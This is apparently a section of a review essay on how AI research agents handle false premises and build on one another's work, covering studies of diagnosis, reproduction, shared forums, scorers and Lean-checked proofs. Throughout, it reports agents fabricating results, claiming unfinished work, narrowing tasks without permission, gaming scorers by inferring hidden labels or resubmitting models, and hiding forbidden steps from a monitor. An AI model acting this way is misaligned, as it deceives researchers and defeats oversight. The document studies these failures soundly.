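### When the new work succeeds anyway

Work built on a false premise can still succeed. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes, three observable traits and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block a gene's activity and watch how the traits changed. It had to name the fault, then propose a treatment to make the traits healthy again.

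All seven language models cured more organisms than they diagnosed. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus found the fault in only 55% of them and Sonnet in 35%. A model can cure an organism without finding the fault because a change to a gene further down the network can compensate for it.

Suppose an agent publishes a wrong diagnosis of an organism's problem, along with a treatment that works. A second agent that uses the treatment will see the organism recover and may take this as support for the diagnosis. The error would cause a visible failure only in work that depends on the diagnosis, such as predicting how the organism would respond to a new combination of changes.

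### Overlooking a failure

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task close to ordinary reuse. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, supplied 15 of their papers and an unpublished follow-up direction for each. Nine agents received each paper with its code and data, the direction, and the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. The agents had no time limit. None of the 135 papers they wrote met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. The most common problems were papers that didn't match their code, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and claims of work the agent had never done. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers.

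A submission failed the overall standard if it missed a single condition, and in 128 submissions the required files or records were inadequate. GPT-6 Astra also judged the submissions, and AI judges tend to favour models that resemble them, so its lead may be somewhat exaggerated.

The researchers read the records of 64 runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently, by treating a narrow check as proof that it had met a broad requirement or by accepting a result despite evidence against it. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the experiments were complete, using the launch script instead of the plan as the reference. The program counted 41 of 41 runs as complete, although four planned experiments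 had never started, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

Lee and colleagues did not look for errors in the 15 source papers. But an agent that accepts its own results despite contrary evidence is unlikely to notice when somebody else's error makes its work fail.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour across more than 25,000 runs in eight areas, from molecular simulation to identifying the ions in a solution. In 68% of the step-by-step records, the agent gathered a result and carried on without using it. In 71% it never updated a belief, and in 26% it revised one because evidence had refuted it. Agents ignored evidence less often in tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses (60%) than in those with a set procedure (82%).

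These percentages count runs, so a run in which the agent ignored one result and used ten others would presumably still be among the 68%. Some runs may also have produced nothing that contradicted the agent, which would make the 26% look worse than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps and was also one of the three models tested, along with GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B. All three are now well behind the best models. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the software around the model for only 1.5%, so better models may help more than better software.

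In another part of the study, agents began with steps from an earlier run in their history. On tasks with a set procedure, agents given steps from a failed run succeeded about as often as usual. This is mildly encouraging, though a run can fail without containing a false claim. On harder tasks, steps from a successful run helped only when they covered nearly the whole solution.

### Noticing the evidence and keeping the answer

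Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. For each question, they made versions of the data in which the evidence for the right answer was intact, missing or reversed. In one run, they deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies the endothelial cells lining blood vessels, and asked which gene identifies those cells. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing from the data but still gave it as the answer.

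The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the evidence was missing, they said in only 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, and they still gave the original answer in 84% of those runs. When the evidence contradicted the original answer, they followed the evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

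This happened partly because the agents had to choose an option. When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, Claude Code agents gave the unsupported answer less than half as often. A scientist might also reasonably distrust data that contradict well-known biology, but most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict.

In the ten questions about particular genes, replacing the gene names with codes raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. So the agents could analyse the data well enough, but when they saw the gene names, their prior beliefs seem to have kept them from following the evidence in some runs.

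Strong prior beliefs could help or harm agents that build on earlier findings. If a false finding is already in a model's training data, an agent may keep believing it even when the agent's own experiment contradicts it. An agent may also resist a new false finding that conflicts with established facts, which would be useful. The researchers in the experiment had reversed the data, so the agents that ignored it were right about real cells. Prior beliefs don't protect against a false new result on an obscure topic, because the model has no strong belief that contradicts it.

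### Making the failure go away

An agent can also notice a failure and get rid of it without finding the cause. In implementation drift, for example, the agent simplifies its method each time the code fails until something runs. It may start out building a planner that searches through possible moves and end up with a standard learning algorithm that doesn't search at all. If a false premise caused the original failure, the simplification may remove the only part of the work that tested that premise.

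For *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce results from published papers. Some agents replaced the required computation with a less demanding one or reduced the size of the problem without saying so. Similarly, in 21 of the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues examined, the agent narrowed the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

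People cut their plans down too, often for good reasons. The risk is that the agent drops exactly the experiment that kept failing.

### Deciding what caused the failure

An agent that takes a failure seriously still faces Duhem's problem, because the cause could be the earlier result or something in its own work. Agents struggled with this kind of reasoning when diagnosing the simulated organisms. In 43 of the 60 organisms, at least one other fault could explain the first symptoms, and an available experiment could distinguish it from the true fault. Agents ran such an experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. One agent suspected the gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fit the true fault and not G008, but after another 14 experiments the agent blamed G008.

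To find out where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same records of 43 real sessions, each cut off just before the diagnosis, and varied how much help the models received.

| What the model had to work with | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| The record, two possible causes, and what each cause predicts | 88–100% |
| The record and two possible causes | 51–74% |
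| The record alone | 37–77% |
| Its own live investigation | 9–58% |

The models could find the decisive experiment in a long record and interpreted it correctly when told what each cause predicted, but they had trouble working out those predictions themselves. An agent whose extension fails needs the same skill to tell whether the earlier result is false or its own code has a bug, because it has to work out what it would see in each case.

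The models were also poor at recognising uninformative evidence. When two causes predicted results that differed by less than the measurement noise, the models correctly called the evidence uninformative only 30–53% of the time. They usually chose the cause whose prediction was slightly closer to the observed result. An agent that reasons this way could conclude from an uninformative failure that a correct result is wrong.

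Real papers make the problem harder because their errors and omissions can look like an agent's mistake. Du and colleagues had eight agent configurations try to reproduce one result from each of 60 papers in computational quantum science. In 18 of the papers, the fault was partly or wholly in the source, where the description, the released code and the reported results did not agree. The researchers identified these cases by comparing the agents' attempts, checking them against the authors' code where available, and having experts verify the discrepancies.

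One paper described a machine-learning method that considers a single feature at each decision, but its code considered all of them. When an agent tested both versions, the method showed the advantage that the paper reported only when the agent followed the code instead of the text.

Another paper reported a score of about 0.59 for how well its data fall into clusters, but the reproduction gave 0.29. Applying the published procedure to the authors' own data gave only 0.24, so the agent's data could not explain the gap. Experts found that the paper had left out a two-step procedure.

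The third paper reported a variance of 0.49 for a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1. The variance of such a quantity cannot exceed 0.25, so the figure had to be wrong. The code had calculated the variance of a different quantity, and rerunning it did not reproduce the published numbers. The experts could not resolve this case.

In each example, the decisive test relied as little as possible on the agent's own work, using the authors' code or data, or a mathematical limit. An agent could run such tests itself if it thought of them. The main finding may still be true when its source has a problem. Experts could repair 17 of the 18 cases, often by supplying a missing detail.

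After the repairs, the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, reproduced about 93% of the remaining 59 papers, while Codex with GPT-6-luna reproduced about 42%. The more reliable an agent is, the more reason it has to suspect the source when a reproduction fails. As a rough illustration, suppose 30% of papers have a problem that always makes reproduction fail, and the two agents fail on 7% and 58% of the other papers. The source is then at fault in 86% of the stronger agent's failures but only 42% of the weaker agent's. If only 5% of papers have such a problem, the shares are 43% and 8%. An unreliable agent is therefore usually right to blame itself first, but this habit also lets false results go undetected.

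### Testing the premise and turning back

Suspecting the right component helps only if the agent tests it properly. In the simulated organisms, agents that both raised and lowered the activity of the faulty component diagnosed it in 71% of sessions. Those that changed it in only one direction did so in 4%, and those that never changed it always failed. Thorough testing may not fully explain the difference, since an agent that already suspects the right component is more likely to test it thoroughly.

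An agent may also have to abandon work it has already done. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports two case studies of how well agents do this. Each agent worked on the central question of an unpublished NeurIPS submission. One submission was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tabular data no longer resembles a model's training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing. They did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

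In their own final reviews, the agents had named many of the same flaws as the human reviewer. In the personas paper, the human reviewer objected that the five main traits looked hand-picked and that one measure might be circular. The agent also called the traits "hand-picked" in its review, and asked how a fixed list of words could measure verbosity rather than topic. In the other paper, the agent had tried six statistics without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap", and the agent said much the same in its review. Some of the other matches were looser. On the second paper's clarity, for instance, the human reviewer complained of irrelevant engineering detail, while the agent criticised the paper's comparison methods.

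Finding the flaws was therefore not the main obstacle. The reviews listed serious flaws among many minor ones and mostly recommended a weak rejection, whereas the experts clearly recommended rejection. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. The agent working on data tables had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours but never changed direction, even though it had about 110 hours left before the original deadline.

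Abandoning an idea after one weak experiment is a different mistake from continuing to rely on a false premise. An agent that gives up this quickly could just as easily reject a true earlier result, and if it recorded the rejection, other agents might stop using that result.

There were only two papers, and their authors knew that an AI system had written the versions they reviewed. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead. Since both papers were bad, it is impossible to tell whether the AI reviews could recognise good work or would have rejected anything. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close, and they disclose this as a possible bias. But a further run on the second paper, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had many of the same problems.

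Lee and colleagues also found that agents backtracked too little in 34 of their 64 runs. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on one division of the data but lost to it when fitted to the full dataset. It also did worse on all three materials used to test whether it transferred. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent wrote the paper anyway, but it listed these shortcomings, so later users at least had a warning.

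### Reporting what went wrong

Agents sometimes report problems readily. Those in the two case studies dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and some in *Infinity Machine* (2026) told their operator about faults in their own test setup. But in 68 of the 135 submissions in *Into the Unknown*, the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not. Agents' willingness to report problems seems to vary a lot with the model and the task.

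A report is also less useful if nobody can tell why the agent changed a belief. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent working from a plan moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to further hypotheses or tests, without ever stating a belief and updating it in light of the evidence. Such an agent might stop relying on a false result without recording that it had done so, or why. The researchers needed a special protocol to make the agent tie each change of belief to a piece of evidence.

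### Errors that pass between subagents

Many research systems consist of several agents, so a bad premise can come from another part of the same system. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. In each, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents write notes from the condensed text, and an orchestrator directs the work and edits or assembles the report. They compared sampled sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received, and counted claims the material did not support and faults in the citations as mistakes.

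In Nvidia's AI-Q, the researcher agents made errors in 70.8% of the sampled sentences. The searchers made errors in 62.0% of their multi-document summaries but in only 3.8% of their snippets from single documents. The orchestrator's rate was 30.9%. Even so, 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator, perhaps because much of what the other agents write never reaches the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation faults. The other 15% or so of the errors in the reports began with another agent, and the orchestrator did not remove them.

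These figures do not measure how many claims were false, because an unsupported claim can be true and a supported one can repeat an error in its source. The automated method also agreed with human judges on only 76% of 50 sampled sentences. But the study suggests a partial remedy. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information, and giving it excerpts from the sources instead of the researchers' notes, raised the share of claims that their citations supported by about 5%.

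Telling an agent to check results may also help. In the two NeurIPS case studies, subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the orchestrator, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five.

Agents that exchange messages as equals may have nobody assigned to check results. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation assured one another that the scorer would inspect their transcripts to judge their work. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes this belief as false. The agents based it on one another's messages rather than on independent evidence.

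## Experiments in which agents built on one another's work

Messages between agents can spread a false belief, as in the OpenAI evaluation, but they can also spread useful methods. Several research groups have let agents read one another's findings. Most measured progress with a score, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly, and few counted how many of the agents' claims were true.

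### Forty papers about one test

In an early direct test from March 2025, Schmidgall and Moor (*AgentRxiv*) built a preprint server for agents and connected it to Agent Laboratory, a system in which agents review the literature, run experiments and write a paper. The agents ran on o3-mini, which is now well behind the best models. They were asked to find ways of prompting a second model, GPT-4o mini, to solve more of the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 benchmark.

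One laboratory wrote 40 papers in a row, reading five of its own earlier papers before each new one. GPT-4o mini solved 70.2% of the problems without any special prompting, and the laboratory's best method raised this to 78.2%. When the laboratory could not read its earlier papers, its best accuracy levelled off at 73.4% to 73.8% after about ten papers. Three more runs of a single laboratory averaged 77.4%, so the first result was not exceptional.

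Schmidgall and Moor then ran three laboratories at once, each with immediate access to the others' papers. The laboratories wrote 120 papers, and their best method reached 79.8%. They passed 76% after seven papers, while the single laboratory had needed 23. But they cost about three times as much ($280 instead of $92) and sometimes duplicated one another's experiments.

The single laboratory's best method prompts the model for two solutions, one cautious and one more creative. If they are similar enough, it keeps the one with the higher confidence. Otherwise, it prompts the model to reconsider. Schmidgall and Moor note that the method resembles older techniques that sample several solutions and take the most common answer. The 70.2% baseline uses one solution per problem, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than from anything new in the method.

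### Invented results on the server

Some of the papers reported results that didn't match the experiment. When a program failed, the repair tool did whatever would remove the error message, sometimes replacing the core of the method with a placeholder. Some programs printed realistic accuracies generated from random numbers. In other cases the experiment crashed and the agent made up results for the paper. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the writing stage encouraged this, because it scored drafts by a conference's reviewing criteria and kept the highest-scoring one, which probably favoured drafts with higher accuracies.

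In the experiments with a single laboratory, people checked the code and output before Schmidgall and Moor reported an accuracy. Their statement about these checks doesn't mention the 79.8% from three laboratories. Schmidgall and Moor also describe no step for removing false papers from the server, where other laboratories could read a paper as soon as an agent submitted it. Unverified papers, including any with invented results, were therefore probably still available to later agents. Nobody measured how often agents relied on them.

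The score may have limited the damage from false claims. If a paper reports 90% for a method that actually achieves 71%, an agent that tries the method will get about 71% and can see that something is wrong, unless its own program also outputs a made-up number. But a large share of the laboratories' experiments scored close to 0% because of bugs, so an agent would have had good reason to blame its own code and move on.

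### How much of the gain could be luck

A score on 500 questions depends partly on which questions were chosen. If a method would solve 70% of all such problems, its score on a random 500 has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. An agent that tries many methods and keeps the one with the best score will tend to pick one whose score was raised by luck. Among 40 independent scores, the highest is on average about 2.2 standard errors above the mean. So if all 40 methods were only as good as the baseline, the best would still look about 4.4 points better.

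| Equally good methods tried | Apparent gain of the best if scores are independent | Apparent gain if scores have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 40 | 4.4 points | 3.1 points |
| 120 | 5.3 points | 3.7 points |

Luck could explain the whole gain of about 3.5 points in the run without access to earlier papers, and a little over half of the 8-point gain in the run with access. But both runs picked their best method using the same test, so this luck should have helped them about equally, and it doesn't explain why the laboratory did better when it could read its own papers.

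The scores were not independent, because every method faced the same 500 questions. Questions that are easy for one method are easy for most, so scores tend to be similar and a method has less room to stand out by luck. The last column of the table shows this effect for a correlation of 0.5. However, the agents also read the earlier scores and built on the methods that had done well. If a method happened to suit those 500 questions, later methods could inherit that advantage and add more luck. Luck can accumulate this way only in a laboratory whose agents read its earlier papers. An agent may also have tried several versions of a method before writing one paper. The total could therefore exceed 4.4 points.

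Picking the best of many runs can account for most of an agent's apparent progress. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that agents on the InnovationEval benchmark did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their own records show they knew about it. Without the selection that went beyond the task's scope, little of the claimed improvement remained.

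Other tests can help separate real improvement from luck. The single laboratory's best method raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 63.1% to 70.8% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and from 74.9% to 81.6% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. The laboratory hadn't chosen the method for its scores on these tests, so selection cannot explain the gains. Schmidgall and Moor also tried the method on five models, including GPT-4o mini, and the results were weaker on average.

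| Test | Without the method, average of five models | With the method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.3% | 83.3% | +1.0 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 52.2% | 51.6% | −0.6 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 74.0% | 77.6% | +3.6 points |
| MedQA | 79.6% | 85.6% | +6.0 points |

The gain on MATH-500, the test that guided the whole search, is only one point, although the five models had less room to improve than GPT-4o mini alone. The method raised GPT-4o mini's average across the four tests from 61.2% to 67.4% in the first comparison, but from 64.5% to 68.3% in the second. The method probably helps, but by less than the headline figure, and not on every subject.

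### Trying until the score improves

In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built to extend papers written by people. It starts with one published paper and its code, looks for limitations, proposes an improvement and has a coding agent implement it. It then revises the method, for up to 50 trials, until a version beats the original result. Finally, it tests which parts of the new method matter and writes a paper.

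Stopping at the first success makes a higher score likely even when the method is no better. If a new method is exactly as good as the original, and each trial independently has an even chance of scoring higher, the chance that at least one of five trials beats the original is 97%. A higher score is therefore weak evidence of a better method unless someone tests the winning version again on new data.

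This kind of reuse also does little to test the original paper. Miyai and colleagues chose the three papers and prepared the code themselves, because they considered agents too unreliable at reproducing published work. The system only had to exceed the original score, which it could do on the same test even if that test was flawed.

An AI reviewer gave the system's papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for papers from earlier systems. But Miyai and colleagues report that such systems may learn to exploit the reviewer's scoring. They also had trouble getting the system to properly cite work and interpret its own results, and they found invented descriptions hard to detect. An agent that relied on the review score could easily build on a paper with any of these faults.

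### Nine agents with unlimited access to a scorer

Newer experiments use much stronger agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code. Their score was the "performance gap recovered", where 100% means the strong model does as well as it would if trained on correct answers.

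Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting which of two chat responses people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. The test data was separate from the training data, and the agents couldn't see its labels. But they could submit predictions for scoring without limit, so Wen and colleagues accept that the test set effectively became part of the search.

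The agents took advantage of this. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting point, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out hidden labels by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. The 97% therefore probably overstates how well the methods work, though it is far above 23%.

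Tests on other data gave mixed results. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks after some retuning, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The researchers tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they adapted it badly, so this test may be weak evidence about the method itself.

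On mathematics and coding, the agents also found shortcuts that used neither the weak model's supervision nor the strong model's abilities. One was to choose the most common answer to a mathematics problem, which was often correct in that dataset. Methods based on such shortcuts also passed a second test, for which Wen and colleagues had taken questions from a different source or a harder level. A held-out test may not reveal a flaw if it contains the same pattern as the training data.

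It is also unclear how much the shared forum helped, because the researchers compared several ways of sharing findings but reported no results for a team that worked without sharing. They found that agents without assigned research directions quickly converged on a few ideas, such as having a model learn from its own answers. Agents that started with different directions progressed faster and ended with a higher score.

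### Tests the agents could not use

A later experiment was better protected against these problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and giving in to a user's false belief. For each behaviour, five agents shared a forum, code and a table of scores. They optimised for three to five benchmarks at once and never saw the test questions. Before training a model, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it could not change afterwards. A monitoring model compared this paper with the code.

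The agents did not know that each behaviour had another benchmark. The method with the highest score beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark in all ten cases. Because the researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, they tested the final choice with Petri, an automated auditing tool that tests a model over several turns of conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every behaviour and conversation length. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

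This is stronger evidence of real progress than the other experiments, because the agents did not choose their methods using the final test. That test still measures behaviour, though, and AI systems do much of the judging. The comparison with people is weaker evidence. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score is also the highest of about 150, and Chen and colleagues warn that this biases it upwards.

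The experiment provides some direct evidence about sharing. When the researchers removed the forum, the share of possible improvement that the agents achieved on one behaviour fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, but each figure comes from a single run. The complete system reached 29.4% in a separate comparison. Unless the two comparisons used different stages of a run, chance alone could produce a difference about as large as the forum's apparent effect.

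Sharing may also have made the agents' work more alike. On the problem of models giving in to users' beliefs, 98% of the methods trained a model on its own better answers, an approach from an influential earlier paper. The methods became slightly less varied during the search, while scores kept rising. Using similar methods did not hurt the scores, but it could hide flaws in the usual approach.

After the runs, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score through noise. Others hid a forbidden step from the monitor or used training data that imitated the benchmarks. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and the researchers reported none of them as a best method. The monitor checked only for cheating, so the 2.4% doesn't include honest mistakes or wrong explanations of why a method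 worked.

### When agents verify one another's results

Some platforms make checking part of the shared record. In *Agora*, a project at Nvidia, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had 13 agents spend nearly 12 days building a language model from the weights of 141 other models, without any training data. Each contribution recorded which earlier contributions it built on. The agents posted 1,703 contributions and reduced the model's prediction error from 3.39 to 1.899 bits per byte of text. The best method built directly or indirectly on 145 earlier contributions.

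The platform rewarded results that other agents reproduced and penalised those they failed to reproduce. Agents posted 165 verifications of 95 contributions and reported no failures. If each of the 95 had an independent 5% chance of being irreproducible and every check were reliable, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 1%. So either the verified results were very reliable or some checks missed failures. The agents also chose what to verify, and may have preferred results that looked sound. The 95 make up less than 6% of all contributions, so the accuracy of the rest is uncertain.

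Reproducing a score also doesn't test the explanation that comes with it, just as curing a simulated organism didn't confirm the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues add that they would need a matched comparison to tell whether sharing led to more discoveries for the same amount of computing.

Other systems filter work earlier. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025), agents review one another's papers, and only accepted papers enter the archive. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents discuss proposals and drop weak ones before running any experiment. Both filters rely on the agents' own judgement, so they could let through errors that the agents all tend to miss. Agents may also produce far more than they verify. In the simulated research communities of *Scientific Liquidity Agents* (2026), agents registered 68 papers in one run and 274 in another but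 completed no successful replications. The simulation used random rules to decide replication outcomes, so it is weak evidence about real research.

### Counting findings instead of points

One good method is enough to raise the best score. If 39 of the 40 papers in the AgentRxiv experiment had been false and the other had described a real improvement, the best score would still have risen. Even the program that Bianchi and colleagues use to score solutions on EinsteinArena doesn't check what agents claim on the discussion board. Agents that optimise a score can discard methods that don't work, but they have less reason to correct a false explanation of a method that works.

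In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave agents the main questions of three published machine-learning papers but withheld the answers. Six agents from three companies worked in Station, an environment where they could publish papers and build on one another's results. The agents had no internet access and no score to optimise. Du and Chung divided each original paper into 10 to 12 findings and counted how many appeared, with evidence, in the agents' final report.

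On average, Station's reports contained 62.7% of the findings, compared with 15.4% for a system in which one agent delegates work to others and 14.4% to 20.6% for AI Scientist-v2. The models may have seen some of the original papers in training, but the other systems ran on the same or similar models, so that exposure probably doesn't explain the gap. Station also differs from the other systems in several ways besides its shared archive. On one task, removing its supervising agent and its regular pauses for self-assessment reduced the share of findings in its reports from 75.8% to 57.9%.

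These percentages measure how many known findings the agents recovered, but not how many of their claims were false. A report with six correct findings gets the same mark whether it contains no false claims or twenty. A claim that matches nothing in the original paper could be a mistake or a discovery, and someone would have to test it to find out which. Du and Chung checked claims from two further tasks that had no original paper, and some closely matched results that other researchers had published independently. But they chose claims that looked promising, so their checks cannot show what share of the archive was wrong.

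## Mathematics and software, where a machine can check the result

In mathematics, a program can check every claim in an archive if someone has written each claim and its proof in a language the program can read.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. An ordinary paper skips steps that an expert would find obvious, but a Lean proof has to account for all of them:

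1. The author writes the definitions and the exact statement of the theorem.
2. The author writes the proof, usually with commands that make Lean work out the routine steps.
3. Lean expands these commands into a complete proof, in which every step applies a definition, a rule of logic or an earlier theorem.
4. A small program called the kernel goes through the complete proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow.

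For example, the sum of two even numbers is even, where a number is even if it is 2 times some whole number. To prove this for a = 2k and b = 2m, the author has to supply the whole number that gives a + b when doubled. That number is k + m, and the kernel accepts that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m) because the library already has a proof of the distributive law. If the author had supplied k × m, the equation would not hold in general and the kernel would reject the proof.

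The kernel checks the finished proof, so it doesn't matter how the author found it or whether the commands had bugs. Other proofs can then use the theorem by name, and anyone who doubts it can rerun the check.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the spread of the prime numbers. He produced it with Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean. He admits he doesn't yet fully understand it, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). A day later, the organisations that support Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. They ran several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and two of these come with formal proofs that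 they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Those that need only the classical version now hold without that assumption, even though no person has read the whole proof. The certificate does not cover the generalised version, which Alpöge also says he has proved.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to read the statement and decide whether it matches what its author meant.

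For example, the twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. A correct formal version is:

*For every n, there is a prime p such that p > n and p + 2 is prime.*

Suppose an agent leaves out "p > n":

*For every n, there is a prime p such that p + 2 is prime.*

This has a one-line proof. Whatever n is, take p = 3, since 5 is prime. Lean would accept the proof, and the agent might save it as "twin_prime_conjecture". Every step is valid, but it proves only that at least one pair of twin primes exists.

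Mistakes in definitions are harder to see. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and an author who forgets this can write a formula that differs from what they intended whenever the result should be negative. A definition can also accidentally exclude everything. If a faulty definition of a smooth flow applied to no flow, Lean would accept a proof that every smooth flow stays smooth forever, because there would be no counterexamples.

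Whether later use exposes such a mistake depends on the kind of use. Suppose a second agent is working in Lean and needs a pair of twin primes above a million. The faulty theorem supplies a prime p but doesn't guarantee that p is above a million, so the agent can't complete its proof and has good reason to go back and read the statement. An agent that reads only the theorem's name and cites it in a paper doesn't run into this problem.

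Formal proof can also keep errors from compounding along a chain of findings. In the earlier example, 20 findings that each had a 95% chance of being right were all right only 36% of the time. If all 20 are Lean theorems and each builds on the last, a misstated lemma can block a later proof but cannot make its conclusion false. Only the last statement and the definitions it uses have to match what the author meant. If 5% of statements don't, the final result is the intended one 95% of the time, however long the chain is.

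A machine-checked proof is easier to trust when someone other than the prover wrote the formal statement. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, so he and Claude could not have adjusted it to suit their proof. For the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, by contrast, the model that found the arguments also put them into Lean. An error in the model's interpretation of a problem could carry over into the formal statement, and Lean would not detect it.

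### The 722 manuscripts

Most of the main results in the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 have no Lean proof. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and they fall into 372 families. A family can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so some manuscripts depend on others in the set.

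Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, based on the repository, that about 42% of the main results had formal proofs by late November. That is about 156 of the 372 if each family has one main result. In October, a company representative estimated that about half the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The two figures may measure different things.

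A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts on October 7. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that the error invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two had taken from it. One false result thus led to two more, a small case of compounding. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying which results depended on which.

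Accounts differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg, while Infobae relays a report that outside experts found it. In both accounts, a check of the work found the error, which writing two further manuscripts based on it had not exposed. Lean would have rejected the first proof because of the wrong sign, so the other two could not have built on it.

The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the set, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because few people have read the rest closely. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026),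 OpenAI itself wrote that the correctness of earlier research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. The number of failures affects how much to trust an unformalised proof. As an invented example, suppose the model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a wrong proof that nobody catches before publication for 2% of the other 3,700. That adds 74 false results, so about one in five published results is false. If the company had posed only 400 problems and the model had solved the same 300, the 2% rate would have added two. Lean would reject the wrong proofs however many problems the model tried.

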